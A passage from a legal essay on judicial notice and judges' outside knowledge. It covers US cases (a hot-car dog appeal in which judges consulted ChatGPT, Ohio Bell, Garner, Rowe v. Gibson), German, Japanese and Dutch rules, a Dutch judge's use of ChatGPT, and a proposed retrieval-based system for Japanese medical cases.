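They also disagreed about who should have to correct a mistaken assumption. Deahl thought that common knowledge should stand unless evidence contradicts it, and that Ross had offered none. The majority replied that a criminal defendant does not have to prove anything. This is probably the majority's best point, but its strength depends on the high standard of proof in criminal cases. In a civil case over who should pay a vet's bill, a court might reasonably have accepted the inference.

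The majority's concern about mitigating facts is useful outside criminal law too. An AI system that reads "delivery" in a purchase contract as the handover of the machine is interpreting the document. If it adds that the company has four years to sue, it is filling a gap in the document, and the answer is correct only if the parties didn't agree to a shorter period elsewhere.

### ChatGPT and the websites

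Deahl then tested his idea of common knowledge on ChatGPT. He asked whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and twenty minutes at 98 degrees with the windows down a few inches. ChatGPT answered that it is very harmful and that the inside could pass 120 degrees in minutes. For comparison, he asked about the facts of a 1970 case in which the court had reversed the conviction of an owner who left a German shepherd outside for about five hours at roughly 25 degrees. ChatGPT's answer amounted to "it depends", which fitted Deahl's view that the court had decided the 1970 case correctly but was wrong in the present one.

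Deahl did not treat ChatGPT as a measure of what people know. It had also correctly told him that element 41 is niobium, which is not common knowledge. He argued that a belief is more likely to be common knowledge if it is true. He also had his three law clerks ask ChatGPT the same question, and each got a slightly different answer beginning with "Yes". Deahl called all this "color commentary", whereas a Dutch judge had used ChatGPT in 2024 to help estimate figures for a judgment.

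The majority responded by asking ChatGPT what a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid would have been worth in 2012, and got an estimate of $3,000 to $5,000. That is well above the $1,000 that jurors in *Long* were not allowed to infer, so a confident answer from ChatGPT evidently does not show that a court would find the evidence sufficient. Deahl then asked whether the Intrepid was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the answer was that it depended on things like mileage and condition. When he asked the equivalent question about the dog, the answer was still yes.

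This doesn't settle much, because Deahl's questions about the dog left out the shade and the officer's impression that Cinnamon looked fine, which were the facts the judges were arguing about. ChatGPT has also presumably learned from many warnings about dogs in hot cars, which people write to protect dogs, not to estimate the odds in a particular case. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* asks whether a chatbot that can report the ordinary meaning of words could also report what an ordinary person would know. The niobium answer suggests a difficulty, because ChatGPT gives familiar and obscure facts in the same tone.

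Judge Howard joined the majority and wrote separately about AI. He approved of how both colleagues had used ChatGPT, because neither had handed the decision over to it. He mentioned reliability and bias, but most of his examples were about the information judges might enter. A tool that trains on the briefs a judge uploads could reveal who will hear a case before the court announces it, or leak a draft of the reasoning. He did not discuss whether the parties should see a judge's queries, and have a chance to answer them, before the court decides.

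The majority also went outside the record without using ChatGPT. To show that common sense can be wrong, it cited the American Kennel Club's claim that a thick double coat can keep a dog cool, and noted that a British animal charity does not list barking as a symptom of heatstroke. It also cited a Department of Energy web page's claim that air under trees can be up to 25 degrees cooler than air above nearby blacktop, and calculated that the inside of Ross's car might have been only 73 degrees. The majority said that it expressed "no opinion on the accuracy" of these sources, that a proper challenge at trial might have debunked them, and that it was not relying on them to decide the appeal.

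This is much more open than citing a fact and leaving readers to assume it was in evidence. Still, the examples help the majority's argument only if they are at least roughly true, so the majority had to vouch for them to some extent. The 73-degree figure is very doubtful because sunlight through the windows heats a parked car. Deahl remarked that nobody has ever opened a car door on a hot day to a gust of cool air. The majority did quote the page and link to it, so readers can see that the department was describing the air under trees, not inside cars.

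## What notice, a hearing and an appeal let others check

A judge who finds a suitable fact must still follow a procedure before relying on it. Rule 201(c) to (f) of the *Rules of Evidence* covers who can ask for judicial notice, when a court can take it, who can object, and what the judge tells the jury. The Constitution also sets a procedural minimum, which the U.S. Supreme Court explained in a case about telephone charges and another about lunch counters.

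### From the request to the jury

Under Rule 201(c), a judge may take notice of a fact without being asked, and must do so if a party asks and supplies the necessary information. In the car crash case, the other driver might give the judge the city's traffic order and ask the judge to accept that the street was one-way northbound. A party's request is the safest way to start because the judge has a document to read, the first driver's lawyer can check the date on it, and the party who asked can appeal if the judge wrongly refuses. When a judge takes notice without being asked, nobody else can check the fact until the judge mentions it.

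Judges also have to catch requests that don't qualify. In *In re Steven Robert Lisse*, a bankruptcy appeal, a federal appeals judge turned down a "Request for Judicial Notice" and published a short explanation in the hope of discouraging similar requests, which had become more frequent.

Rule 201(d) lets a court take notice at any stage, including on appeal. This can help a party who forgot to prove something obvious, such as which county a city is in. But the later a court takes notice, the less the other side can do to dispute the fact. During a trial, the driver's lawyer could call someone from the city's traffic department to testify, but an appeal court hears no witnesses.

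Rule 201(e) gives a party who asks in time a hearing on whether the court should take notice and what exactly the fact is. The driver's lawyer could use the hearing to argue that people in the district don't generally know the direction of a side street. Or the lawyer could accept the traffic order but point out that it took effect in June, a month after the crash. The second kind of objection is probably more useful in practice, because a reliable source may still not establish what the judge thinks it does.

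However, the rule does not require the judge to warn anyone. The drafting committee wrote that a party might learn of the court's plans from the other side's request or from a hint by the judge, or might get no warning at all. It admitted that a lack of warning was more likely because judges often fail to realise that they are taking notice. It therefore let parties ask for a hearing afterwards, because a court could not fairly call such a request late.

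A chance to be heard only helps a party who can see what the judge relied on. A lawyer who reads in the decision that the street was one-way can ask to be heard on that fact. But if the judge only calls the driver "careless", the judge may have based that on an unstated belief about the street.

Even when a judge mentions outside knowledge, an appeal court has to work out whether it affected the decision. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to do this in the case of a prisoner named Wood, who argued that he was not mentally competent to be executed. An expert for the state had testified that prisoners commonly believe officials are persecuting them, and the trial judge remarked that this matched his own experience as a judge. The appeal court decided that the trial judge had not taken improper judicial notice, because he had based his decision on the experts' evidence. That may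 well be right, but his experience presumably also made him readier to believe the state's expert, and no one can tell from the record by how much.

The last step, Rule 201(f), requires jurors to accept a noticed fact in civil cases but lets them reject it in criminal ones. The committee wanted noticed facts to be conclusive in both, reasoning that the right to a jury does not extend to matters beyond reasonable dispute. The rule treats criminal cases differently because a committee of the House of Representatives thought that binding the jury was contrary to the spirit of the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees a jury trial to people accused of crimes.

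The Ninth Circuit's *Judicial Notice*, a page of model wording for trial judges, has the judge tell a criminal jury that it can accept a judicially noticed fact as true but does not have to. It advises judges to say this when they take notice, so jurors know from the start how to treat the fact. In *United States v. Chapel* (1994), the appeal court approved a similar instruction about whether a bank had federal deposit insurance, because it left the jurors to decide the facts.

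Jurors are unlikely to catch many errors this way, because the judge has just told them that the court accepts the fact as proved, and they have probably heard nothing against it. The main effect is that a judge alone cannot establish part of a crime.

In a civil case, the hearing before the judge is the last chance to correct the fact during the trial. The committee expected no contrary evidence to reach the jury. It argued that allowing such evidence would disadvantage the objecting party, who would have to follow the rules on admissible evidence while the other side would not. In its view, the hearing gave "ample protection". But that protection depends on a party requesting the hearing, and the party may not know there is anything to contest.

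### A refund based on secret figures

Congress can change Rule 201, but the Constitution sets a minimum. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Ohio Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Utilities Commission of Ohio* (1937), decided before Rule 201 existed, the U.S. Supreme Court applied this requirement to a state commission that regulated telephone charges.

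The commission had spent years working out whether Ohio Bell charged too much. It allowed the company a percentage return on the value of its property, so a lower valuation meant a lower permitted profit and a larger refund to customers. Both sides submitted thousands of pages of evidence on the property's value as of June 30, 1925. The commission valued the part used for calls within Ohio at about $93.7 million.

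In 1934 the commission announced that it had also worked out values for 1926 to 1933, by multiplying the 1925 value by a percentage for each year, such as 76.8% for 1932. The company had received no warning. The commission said it had used tax valuations of land, price indices in a magazine called *Engineering News Record*, and an Illinois court's findings about the prices of telephone equipment. The company asked to see the material and reply to it. The commission refused, and eventually ordered refunds of about $11.8 million.

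For 1932, the commission allowed a return of 5.5% and found excess earnings of $908,335. Applying 95% instead of 76.8% to only the property the commission had valued in 1925 would have raised the permitted profit by about $938,000 and eliminated the excess.

Justice Cardozo, writing for the Court, accepted that judges could take notice of the Depression and the fall in prices, but not of how far prices had fallen for a particular industry in a particular year. Only experts would know that, and they might disagree. Similarly, he wrote, a court could notice that Confederate money lost value during the Civil War, but not how much it had lost at a certain time and place.

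Cardozo then raised an objection he thought went deeper. Nobody outside the commission knew which facts it had noticed, and there was "no way to find them out". It was as if a judge had said, "I looked at the statistics in the Library of Congress", and said nothing more. Under Ohio law the company's only appeal was to the state's supreme court, which had to work from the commission's record. That court had not seen where the figures came from, so it had upheld them on the commission's word. Cardozo called the process "condemnation without trial".

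This second objection would apply even if every percentage had been correct. Cardozo wrote that if the commission had at least copied its price lists into its findings, the company could have challenged its conclusions on appeal. Ohio defended the order by arguing that the commission had had evidence about equipment prices all along. But equipment made up less than 30% of the value of the company's plant, by its own calculation, and nobody could tell how much weight the commission had given those prices.

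The commission had also named some of its sources, including a magazine, but the company needed to know which figures the commission took from the magazine and how it calculated 76.8% from them. An AI answer could have the same problem. If it attributed the four-year deadline to "general legal knowledge", the company with the defective machine would learn that the deadline isn't in its contract, but would still have to find out which state's law the system used before it could look for exceptions.

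### Students at a lunch counter

The U.S. Supreme Court extended the argument to criminal trials in *Garner v. Louisiana* (1961). In three incidents in Baton Rouge, police had arrested sixteen Black students for disturbing the peace after they sat quietly at lunch counters reserved for white customers. A judge sentenced each student to four months in prison, with three months suspended if they paid a $100 fine.

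The prosecution needed evidence that the students' conduct would foreseeably disturb or alarm the public, and it had almost none. The manager of the Kress store testified that he had feared a disturbance, but he had been eating at the same counter and finished his lunch before calling the police. He never asked the students to leave. At the drugstore, one of the students had bought an umbrella without difficulty just before sitting down.

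Louisiana argued before the Supreme Court that the trial judge had taken judicial notice of race relations in the South, as state law allowed, and had concluded that trouble was likely. Chief Justice Warren replied that nothing in the records showed that the judge had taken judicial notice of anything. If the Court accepted the argument, prosecutors could fill gaps in their evidence after the trial. Defendants would not know what evidence they had been convicted on, would have no chance to dispute it or the conclusions drawn from it, and could not get a proper review on appeal. The Court reversed the convictions because no evidence supported them.

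Justice Frankfurter agreed with the result. He wrote that a judge's private knowledge could not establish an essential element of a crime, nor could facts that were merely well known, unless the prosecution presented them so that the defendant could answer. He allowed an exception for what was "incontestably obvious".

Justice Douglas would have agreed with the majority on this part of the case if the arrests had happened in the Pacific Northwest, the region he knew best. But in Louisiana, he thought, the mere presence of a Black customer at a whites-only counter might provoke some people as much as a fist fight would elsewhere, and a court could take notice of that even in a criminal case. He still voted to reverse, because the state could not enforce segregation in places open to the public.

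Widespread hostility to integration does not establish that a disturbance was about to happen at Kress, though Douglas was probably right about what people in Louisiana knew. Frankfurter suggested that a store owner who welcomed Black customers in other departments might respond to a peaceful challenge by changing the policy. If the trial judge had announced that he was assuming a disturbance was imminent, the students' lawyers could have pointed to the manager's unhurried lunch as evidence against it.

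### Accepting more facts and allowing more rebuttal

Federal agencies decide some disputes in trial-like hearings. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies operate, has a version of judicial notice called official notice. Under 5 U.S.C. 556(e), when a decision rests on official notice of an important fact not in the evidence, a party who asks in time gets "an opportunity to show the contrary".

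The committee behind Rule 201 cited section 556(e) when it explained the rule's hearing on request. But Rule 201(e) lets a party argue about whether the court should take notice and of what, while section 556(e) lets the party try to prove that the fact is false. Section 556(e) also does not require the fact to be beyond reasonable dispute. This is close to the approach Davis wanted for courts, and his 1942 article was about evidence before agencies.

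An agency that hears thousands of similar claims has good reason to prefer this procedure. Proving the same technical fact in every case is wasteful if hardly anyone disputes it, and the few parties who do can bring evidence. The Ohio commission could have followed such a procedure by publishing its price indices and inviting the company to reply. That might not have saved the order, since Cardozo also held that the size of the price fall was not a proper subject for notice. But he also said that notice normally only spares a party from producing the usual evidence, and that the opponent can still dispute the fact.

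A lower standard for accepting facts therefore often comes with a stronger right to rebut them, but the two don't have to go together. In federal criminal trials, the standard is strict and the jury can still reject the fact. A wrongful conviction is serious enough to justify both protections. So whoever writes such a rule has to choose both how strict the standard is and how strong the right to rebut is. The sensible combination depends on how burdensome proof is, how bad a mistake would be, and whether the other side can actually answer.

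Ohio Bell could afford experts on land prices, but people who claim disability benefits often can't afford a doctor's testimony, so a right to show the contrary is much less useful to them. The committee noted that several courts had questioned whether officials without medical training should use medical textbooks to decide disability claims. Cardozo thought regulators' broad powers made a fair and open hearing more necessary, which seems especially true when the people before them have little money.

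### A prisoner's heartburn medicine

The hardest case for Rule 201 may be one in which the judge's research helps the party without money. In *Rowe v. Gibson*, a Seventh Circuit decision, Posner (2015) wrote that a prison doctor had told Jeffrey Rowe, an Indiana prisoner with acid reflux, to take a Zantac pill twice a day. For more than a year Rowe kept the pills in his cell and took them when he felt the need. In January 2011 the prison confiscated them, and from then on nurses gave him one pill at 9:30 a.m. and another at 9:30 p.m. The prison served meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m.

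Rowe complained of severe pain and sued the prison's medical staff. He said he needed the pills with his meals. He could in theory have bought Zantac from the prison shop and kept it in his cell, but 13 months' supply would have cost almost $1,300, and he had spent about $60 there in a similar period.

William Wolfe, a prison doctor and one of the people Rowe was suing, said that the time of day did not matter because each pill worked fully for twelve hours. Rowe had no lawyer or expert, and the trial judge had refused his requests for both. She granted summary judgment to the staff, deciding the case without a trial because she saw no genuine dispute about an important fact.

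Judge Richard Posner looked up Zantac on the manufacturer's website. The manufacturer recommended taking it 30 to 60 minutes before eating to prevent symptoms, and claimed only that a pill "lasts up to 12 hours". Posner also cited the National Institutes of Health, the Mayo Clinic, WebMD and Wikipedia, and used a website that rates doctors to show that Wolfe specialised in preventive medicine, not digestive diseases. The appeal court sent Rowe's claim back to the trial court.

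*Judicial Fact-Finding Run Amok* (Blackman, 2015), a blog post by a long-standing critic of Posner, reprints much of what the three appeal judges wrote. Posner distinguished background information that a judge looks up, facts that qualify for judicial notice, and facts that courts normally establish through evidence from both sides. He thought information from highly reputable medical websites fell between the last two, and was closer to judicial notice in this case because the defendants had offered little evidence and the court only had to decide whether there was a genuine dispute. He did not treat the websites as conclusive, or even certify that they were probably correct, and he accepted that the parties must have a reasonable chance to reply to internet research.

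Posner's main argument was about inequality between the parties. He wrote that it was "heartless to make a fetish of adversary procedure" when a prisoner without a lawyer faced a private law firm and the state attorney general and had no practical way to answer a doctor's statement that might have been wrong.

Judge Hamilton dissented from this part of the decision. He argued that the research failed Rule 201(b) because the best time to take Zantac was not generally known or beyond reasonable dispute, and failed Rule 201(e) because the court had given the parties no opportunity to be heard. He described Posner's middle category as "non-adversarial evidence that the court believes is probably correct". He also pointed out that the Seventh Circuit reversed trial judges when they decided cases on research of this kind.

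Hamilton also rejected the defence that Posner had only shown that a dispute existed. Summary judgment depends on whether the evidence in the record would let a reasonable jury find for Rowe, and the websites were not in the record. I still think Posner's use of them is easier to defend than using them to throw out Rowe's claim, which would have left no further hearing at which to correct a mistake. Here, the staff could bring a specialist to the next hearing. Having to keep fighting a case they had won was a real burden on them, but a smaller harm than an error that could not be corrected.

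They needed the chance because it isn't obvious which of the Mayo Clinic's instructions applied to Rowe. On its page, the clinic also told patients who took two doses a day to take one in the morning and one before bedtime, which is fairly close to the prison's schedule. Posner set this advice aside because the clinic limited it to prescription strengths, and Rowe's pills were available without a prescription. But a doctor had prescribed them to Rowe for long-term use. A specialist could probably have settled the question in a few minutes. Posner himself suggested that the trial judge appoint a neutral expert in digestive diseases, whose evidence both sides could question.

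Judge Rovner, the third member of the panel, thought the court didn't need the websites. At this stage it had to believe Rowe's account of his pain, and that account was enough to justify a trial. Her approach seems better, because Rowe had taken the pills both ways and could compare them. Hamilton thought that approach would significantly rewrite the law on medical care for prisoners, since the only expert evidence in the record favoured the staff.

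### A tie, and a disclaimer

The defendants asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that they had not received due notice of the evidence from the internet, according to the National Law Review. The court then appointed a lawyer for Rowe, who replied that the debate about research was "lively" but not essential to the result, according to Foley & Lardner's *Much Ado About Nothing*.

The judges split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the decision standing. Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit* lists Easterbrook, Kanne, Sykes and Hamilton as voting for a rehearing, and Wood, Posner, Rovner and Williams as voting against. Judge Flaum did not take part.

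Three of the four judges who voted against rehearing Rowe's case, Wood, Rovner and Williams, may have done so simply because they thought the result was right, not because they approved of internet research. In an earlier case about how long poultry workers took to change into protective gear, Posner had timed court staff putting it on and taking it off. Wood was "startled" that a court would use such an experiment to resolve a dispute, and Rovner and Williams later joined her in objecting to the decision.

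Posner and Rovner played down the research in the order refusing a rehearing. They wrote that nobody should read the decision as "suggesting anything at all about the propriety of internet research", and that the research had been unnecessary to the outcome. The original opinion is hard to reconcile with this. The Indiana Lawyer's *Prisoner’s Zantac lawsuit gives federal judges heartburn* quotes the opinion's list of grounds for the decision, which ends with the "cautious, limited Internet research" that the judges had done because the parties had not. The majority in the case of the dog in the hot car similarly cited web pages while saying that it was not relying on them.

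The middle category also survived. In 2020 a bankruptcy court in Illinois cited Posner's opinion in support of "an expanded notion of proper judicial inquiry". Martin (2015), in *"Googling" Your Way to Justice*, thought Posner was almost right but needed firmer rules, and proposed a test to identify vulnerable litigants without lawyers. A court could then take notice of certain facts for those litigants early in a case.

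### The ethics rule on searching

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national organisation of lawyers, took a stricter line in its 2017 Formal Opinion 478, which interprets the ABA's model code of conduct for judges. States can adopt or modify the code. Rule 2.9(C) bars judges from investigating the facts of a case independently and lets them consider only the evidence and any facts that qualify for judicial notice. The American Judges Association's *I Will Just Look it Up on the Internet* (2018) explains that an official comment extends this rule to electronic sources. One reason the opinion gives is that online information may be short-lived, biased or false.

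The ABA Journal's *May judges search the internet for facts?* says judges can still search for law online, including cases that neither side has cited. For factual research, the ABA opinion offers four guidelines. According to the American Inns of Court's *ABA Issues Opinion on Judges’ Use of Internet for Factual Research*, the first is to ask whether the judge needs the information to decide the case. By the panel's later account, the research in Rowe's case would have failed this test.

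The opinion is also stricter than Rule 201 about telling the parties in advance. A judge who wants to take notice of other court records, such as an old conviction, should first tell the parties, check that the records concern the right person, and avoid sealed records. The ABA Journal's *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* adds that judges may not get around the ban by having their clerks search. Some states make exceptions in their own codes. Montana's, for instance, lets judges consult online court records at bail and sentencing hearings.

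If Posner had sent the parties his list of websites and given them two weeks to reply, they would have caught the problem with the Mayo Clinic's page before the decision. Rowe might not have been able to say much, but the defendants' lawyers could have.

The ban is difficult to enforce because a search leaves nothing in the record unless the judge mentions it. Posner cited his websites and gave the date he visited them, which is roughly the kind of record Bellin and Ferguson want courts to keep so that others can review their decisions. If he had read the same pages and left them out of his opinion, the defendants would have had nothing to object to.

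## The ban on a judge's private knowledge in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands

A judge who wants to take notice of a fact under Rule 201 has to decide whether anyone could reasonably dispute it. Civil courts in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands start from a ban on deciding cases on private knowledge, which is what a judge knows about the matter from outside the proceedings. The law makes an exception for notorious facts, which are so widely known that proving them would waste time.

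American law also has a rule about the source of a judge's belief, but it disqualifies the judge instead of barring the use of the knowledge. Under 28 U.S.C. 455(b)(1), a federal judge with personal knowledge of disputed evidentiary facts must step aside. A judge who saw the car crash at issue must do so even if the view was clear, because the judge would in effect be a witness whom neither side could cross-examine. For judicial notice under Rule 201, however, how the judge learned a fact hardly matters. If everyone in the district knows that a street is one-way, a judge who first learned it from a traffic fine can still take notice of it.

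Under a ban on private knowledge, the judge stays on the case but must disregard that knowledge. This takes fewer resources than finding another judge but is harder to enforce, because nobody can check whether the judge has disregarded it.

### Obvious facts in Japan and Germany

In the English version on Japanese Law Translation, a government website, Article 179 of Japan's Code of Civil Procedure exempts "facts admitted by a party in court and obvious facts" from proof. Under Article 159, a party who does not clearly deny an allegation during oral arguments normally counts as having admitted it. The exemption for obvious facts therefore matters mainly when a party disputes the fact or nobody has mentioned it.

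Article 179 does not mention private knowledge. Ishihara and colleagues trace the ban to the rule that Japanese civil judges decide solely on what the parties submit, which protects the parties' procedural rights. But judges are supposed to keep up with statutes, precedents and social norms, and there is a debate about how much they may find out for themselves. The accepted position is that a judge can use specialised knowledge without evidence only if the relevant experts have critically tested it and the parties have a chance to contest it.

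Under section 291 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, facts that are obvious to the court need no proof ("Tatsachen, die bei dem Gericht offenkundig sind, bedürfen keines Beweises."). McCorkle (2018), in *Allgemeinkundigkeit*, a book about whether this rule allows judges to search the internet, explains that it covers two kinds of fact. Some are facts the court's judges learned in their official capacity, usually in earlier cases. Others are generally known, such as the fact that Germany borders Austria.

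German commentators expressly state that the facts known to the court do not include what a judge learned privately. A judge who learned in a trial last year that a street was one-way would not need proof of it this year, but a judge who learned it while driving home would, unless the fact was also generally known.

### When judges look things up

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court defines generally known facts to include those that sensible and experienced people can easily confirm in reliable sources open to everyone. Because of the internet, this now covers a great deal. McCorkle found that German courts applied section 291 to the weather, companies' standard terms, instruction manuals, the prices of used goods, and whether a Polish telephone number was a landline. The judges often searched in their own offices, without the parties present.

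A judge's private knowledge can still enter a ruling as a fact "known to the court". A Stuttgart court used this description when it accepted that taxi firms share central booking offices. It relied on the presiding judge's own observation and an internet encyclopedia, neither of which was connected to earlier cases. Few people would dispute the fact about taxis, but the label made a private observation look official.

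German lawyers disagree about how far such searches may go. The judge Dötsch defends searches even for facts that no party has raised, as long as the source is reliable and the parties get a hearing. He says he is a fan of archived copies of websites. Greger, a legal commentator, calls this fishing. If the parties have not raised a fact, he would let judges look it up only when it is generally known in the narrow sense, such as the year of a famous event.

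McCorkle goes further and opposes any use of section 291 for searches without the parties. She reads the section as letting a court use knowledge it already has, which a court that needs to search lacks. Widely shared knowledge is some evidence of truth, and it also protects the judge's neutrality, because the judge knows only what everyone else knows. A search result depends on one judge's assessment of a web page. She would have a court that lacks the knowledge either search with the parties taking part or obtain official information, which can also come from the internet.

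Her examples of official information include weather records and price indices, so her approach probably adds little work for routine facts. For everything else, whether the court may use a fact depends on how it learned it. A judge who reads an accurate page without the parties breaks the rules, even though reading the same page with them would have been allowed.

### Common knowledge in the Netherlands

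Article 149(2) of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure exempts facts of common knowledge and general rules of experience from proof, and judges can use both without being asked. In *Een kwart eeuw feiten en ervaringsregels van algemene bekendheid*, a review of 25 years of Dutch case law, Hoogervorst and Memelink (2016) quote a description of this power as an exception to the ban on judges adding to the facts the parties put forward.

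Dutch courts have accepted some facts as common knowledge that are less obvious than the country's position on the North Sea, such as that thieves fish car keys out of garages' letterboxes and then steal the cars. Rules of experience are looser generalisations, such as that a letter sent by ordinary post may arrive late or that people who do the same job every day become less careful. For both categories, the judge has to consider whether the knowledge is widespread, because knowing something personally is not enough. The knowledge can be regional, though. For example, people familiar with Aruba's climate know that roads there may be slippery after rain.

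Dutch lawmakers defined facts of common knowledge as notorious facts that any normally developed person knows "or can know from sources accessible to everyone". The definition dates from 1969, according to Hoogervorst and Memelink. If courts read it literally today, almost anything on the internet would count as common knowledge, and judges could freely add it to a case.

On February 8, 2008, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a court that had taken information from a newspaper should have put that information to the parties first. *Netherlands lower court use of GenAI in a ruling sparks controversy*, an article by the law firm CMS, explains that the information was not common knowledge just because anyone could have read the newspaper.

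The Supreme Court applied the same principle to the internet in two rulings in 2011. In the case decided on September 9, a financial guardian, someone who manages money for a person under legal protection, had bought an administration system at that person's expense. An appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch ordered the guardian to refund the price, because the system mainly helped with the guardian's own administration. Schuurmans, Pill and Groothuis (2012) report in *De rechter op internet* that the appeal court had looked up on its own initiative what the software was and how it worked, which was not in the case file.

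The Supreme Court set the decision aside because the appeal court had used the information against the guardian, who had no opportunity to see it and reply. This reasoning applies even if the website was accurate. A product page might describe the software correctly and still leave out how this guardian used it, which the guardian could have explained. In 2014 the same appeal court showed the parties what it had found on Google before using it.

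A 2016 Dutch criminal case concerned what counts as common knowledge. The Amsterdam appeal court had found online that *Aloe capensis* is a different plant from *Aloe vera*, and it relied on this in convicting someone. The Supreme Court overturned the decision. It held that a fact is not common knowledge just because people can look it up, and that commonly known facts normally require no specialist knowledge and are not reasonably open to dispute.

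That standard is close to Rule 201's, but the duty to inform the parties is stronger, since Rule 201 gives a hearing only to a party who asks for one. It is less clear whether Dutch judges must also tell the parties about a fact that they find online and consider common knowledge. CMS treats common knowledge as exempt, while Hoogervorst and Memelink think the judge should still put the fact to the parties. Their view seems wiser, because a judge who had to look something up has little basis for saying that everybody knows it.

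Different searches need different treatment. Schuurmans and colleagues compare reading Wikipedia for general background to opening an encyclopedia, which judges have always done without telling anyone. But they compare looking at a street on Google Street View to an official site visit, where the court must tell the parties the time and place so that they can attend, and makes a written record. They therefore recommend that the judge and the parties look at the images together in the courtroom, or that the parties at least get a chance to respond. They also suspect that judges search far more often than they disclose in their judgments.

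### ChatGPT and the solar panels

On June 7, 2024, a judge at the Gelderland district court decided a dispute between two neighbours. One had extended his roof, and the other claimed that this had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. To estimate the damage, the judge needed to know how long the panels would last and what electricity cost. He or she estimated, "partly on the basis of ChatGPT", that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years on average, and settled on 27.5 (translated in DutchNews.nl, *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*, 2024).

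The judge also used ChatGPT for the average price of electricity and for a finding that damaged insulation material could not be reused, according to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter* (van Duin and Rietveld, 2025), an article on how civil judges might use such tools.

The lifespan of a solar panel does not look like common knowledge under the Supreme Court's standard. Estimating it takes some expertise, and DutchNews.nl notes that some experts put it as high as 40 years. Panels from 2009 would have about twelve years left after the judgment if they last 27.5 years, and about twenty-five if they last 40. If the compensation covers the rest of the panels' life, the higher figure could roughly double that part of the compensation. So the owner of the panels had a good reason to challenge the estimate, and his neighbour might have argued for less than 27.5 years.

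An average electricity price is easier to establish because a judge can take it from published figures. But few people know it offhand, and someone still has to choose the period and decide whether to include taxes. Whether the insulation was reusable depends on how badly that particular material was damaged, which no general source could show.

One complaint about the judgment was that ChatGPT was an unreliable source. Van Duin and Rietveld point out that the version available at the time could not search the internet, so the figures came from what the model had learned in training. A court spokesman replied that the judge had used several sources and that ChatGPT's answers had not been decisive. That is somewhat reassuring about the figures, but the neighbours can't tell from it which other sources the judge used or how much weight each one had. Ohio Bell had the same difficulty with the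 commission's percentages.

The other complaint was about fair hearing. According to CMS, critics said that nobody could tell what ChatGPT's answer was based on, and that this made it harder for the neighbour to defend himself. Under Dutch law, a court must not decide against a party on evidence it had no chance to comment on, including when the court estimates damage.

An unreliable source and the lack of a chance to respond are separate complaints. If the judge had taken the lifespan from a reliable engineering study but first mentioned it in the judgment, the judge would still have made the same mistake as the appeal court in the guardian's case. Sending both neighbours ChatGPT's answer a month before deciding would have given them a fair chance to respond, but the number would still have been doubtful.

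Some Dutch lawyers suggested that the judgment was acceptable as long as the parties had been able to debate ChatGPT's answer, as they would the results of a judge's Google search. Van Duin and Rietveld reject the comparison because a judge who searches Google can show the parties a page, while ChatGPT's output is not an original source that anyone can verify. They see little point in asking the parties to comment on it, especially if the parties don't know which version of ChatGPT the judge used or what the judge typed.

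They are right that the version and the prompt matter, and even the same question can produce different answers, as Judge Deahl's clerks found. But that does not make a chance to respond nearly useless. The owner of the panels could have produced the manufacturer's specifications, or a witness who thought that panels last 40 years, without knowing how ChatGPT arrived at its figure. He could not have looked for a mistake in its reasoning or its sources, however, and this is a real loss because it leaves the party who objects to do the research that the judge did not do.

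CMS suggests that judges use such a tool to find sources, not as a source itself. The judge would follow the references in the answer, check that they are reliable, and give the underlying data to the parties if the point is reasonably debatable. This would address both complaints reasonably well when the references are good. It would not help when an answer comes only from the model's memory, because there would be no references to check.

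### A Japanese proposal for medical cases

Ishihara and colleagues want to build the ban on private knowledge into a RAG system. In Japanese lawsuits about medical treatment, the court first works out which points the parties actually dispute. Doctors who serve as technical advisers explain the medicine to the judges, and this involves reading a large volume of legal and medical documents. The proposed system would take over some of that work, and it would have to meet three requirements:

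1. **Permitted sources.** The system may retrieve only material that the relevant expert community has critically examined, and both parties must have equal access to it.
2. **Answers from those sources.** The content of an answer must come from the retrieved material and be faithful to it.
3. **The right date.** The material must date from the period that matters for the question in dispute.

The first requirement applies the two conditions for a judge's use of specialised knowledge. Limiting the search to reviewed sources addresses reliability, and equal access lets each side check and dispute the information. A solar panel estimate from ChatGPT's memory would meet neither condition.

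The less obvious requirement about dates may be the most useful part of the proposal. Suppose a surgeon operated in 2015, a new guideline in 2020 advised against the technique, and the trial ends in 2026. The court needs to judge the surgeon's negligence by the medical knowledge of 2015, but it should decide whether the operation caused the patient's injury using the best knowledge available when the oral proceedings close. If a system always retrieved the latest guideline, the surgeon would be blamed for not following advice published five years after the operation.

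A model's memory is poorly suited to this because it mixes material from many years, usually without dates. Medical knowledge also changes fairly quickly. Ishihara and colleagues cite an estimate by Shigeto Yonemura, a doctor and professor of medical law, that about a fifth of even authoritative material is out of date within five years. Old and new views can coexist, so a date alone does not always show which view is accepted. The proposal would therefore also use citation networks, which record how later documents refer to earlier ones.

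To enforce the second requirement, an evaluator would check the source of the information in an answer. The answer would be inappropriate if any of that information came from pretraining (the model's initial training) or contradicted the retrieved documents.

This is a rule about use, and the ready-made measure that the proposal describes only tests support. The measure belongs to Ragas, a software package for evaluating RAG systems, and works like this:

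*faithfulness score = claims that the retrieved documents support ÷ all claims in the answer*

An answer scores 0.9 if the documents support nine of its ten claims. But a model could produce all ten claims from memory and still score 1.0 if the documents happened to agree with them, even though the answer would be inappropriate under the proposed rule. The evaluator would need data attribution, which means methods for tracing a model's output to the data behind it, to catch such an answer. Ishihara and colleagues note that existing work mostly traces outputs to training data, and that a RAG system needs a more complex analysis because the documents and the model's memory compete.

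It is unclear whether a court should care about the perfect score in this example. If a clinical guideline supports a claim and both parties can read it, they can check and dispute the claim whether or not the model used the guideline. The rule is easier to justify for claims that the documents don't support, because the parties then have nothing to examine.

The proposed rule is also stricter than the ban on which it is based. Under Article 179, Japanese judges do not need proof of obvious facts, but the proposal has no similar exception for the model. Read literally, the rule would make an answer inappropriate if it explained from memory that the heart pumps blood. A workable version would probably need a similar exception, and somebody would then have to decide which medical facts are obvious.

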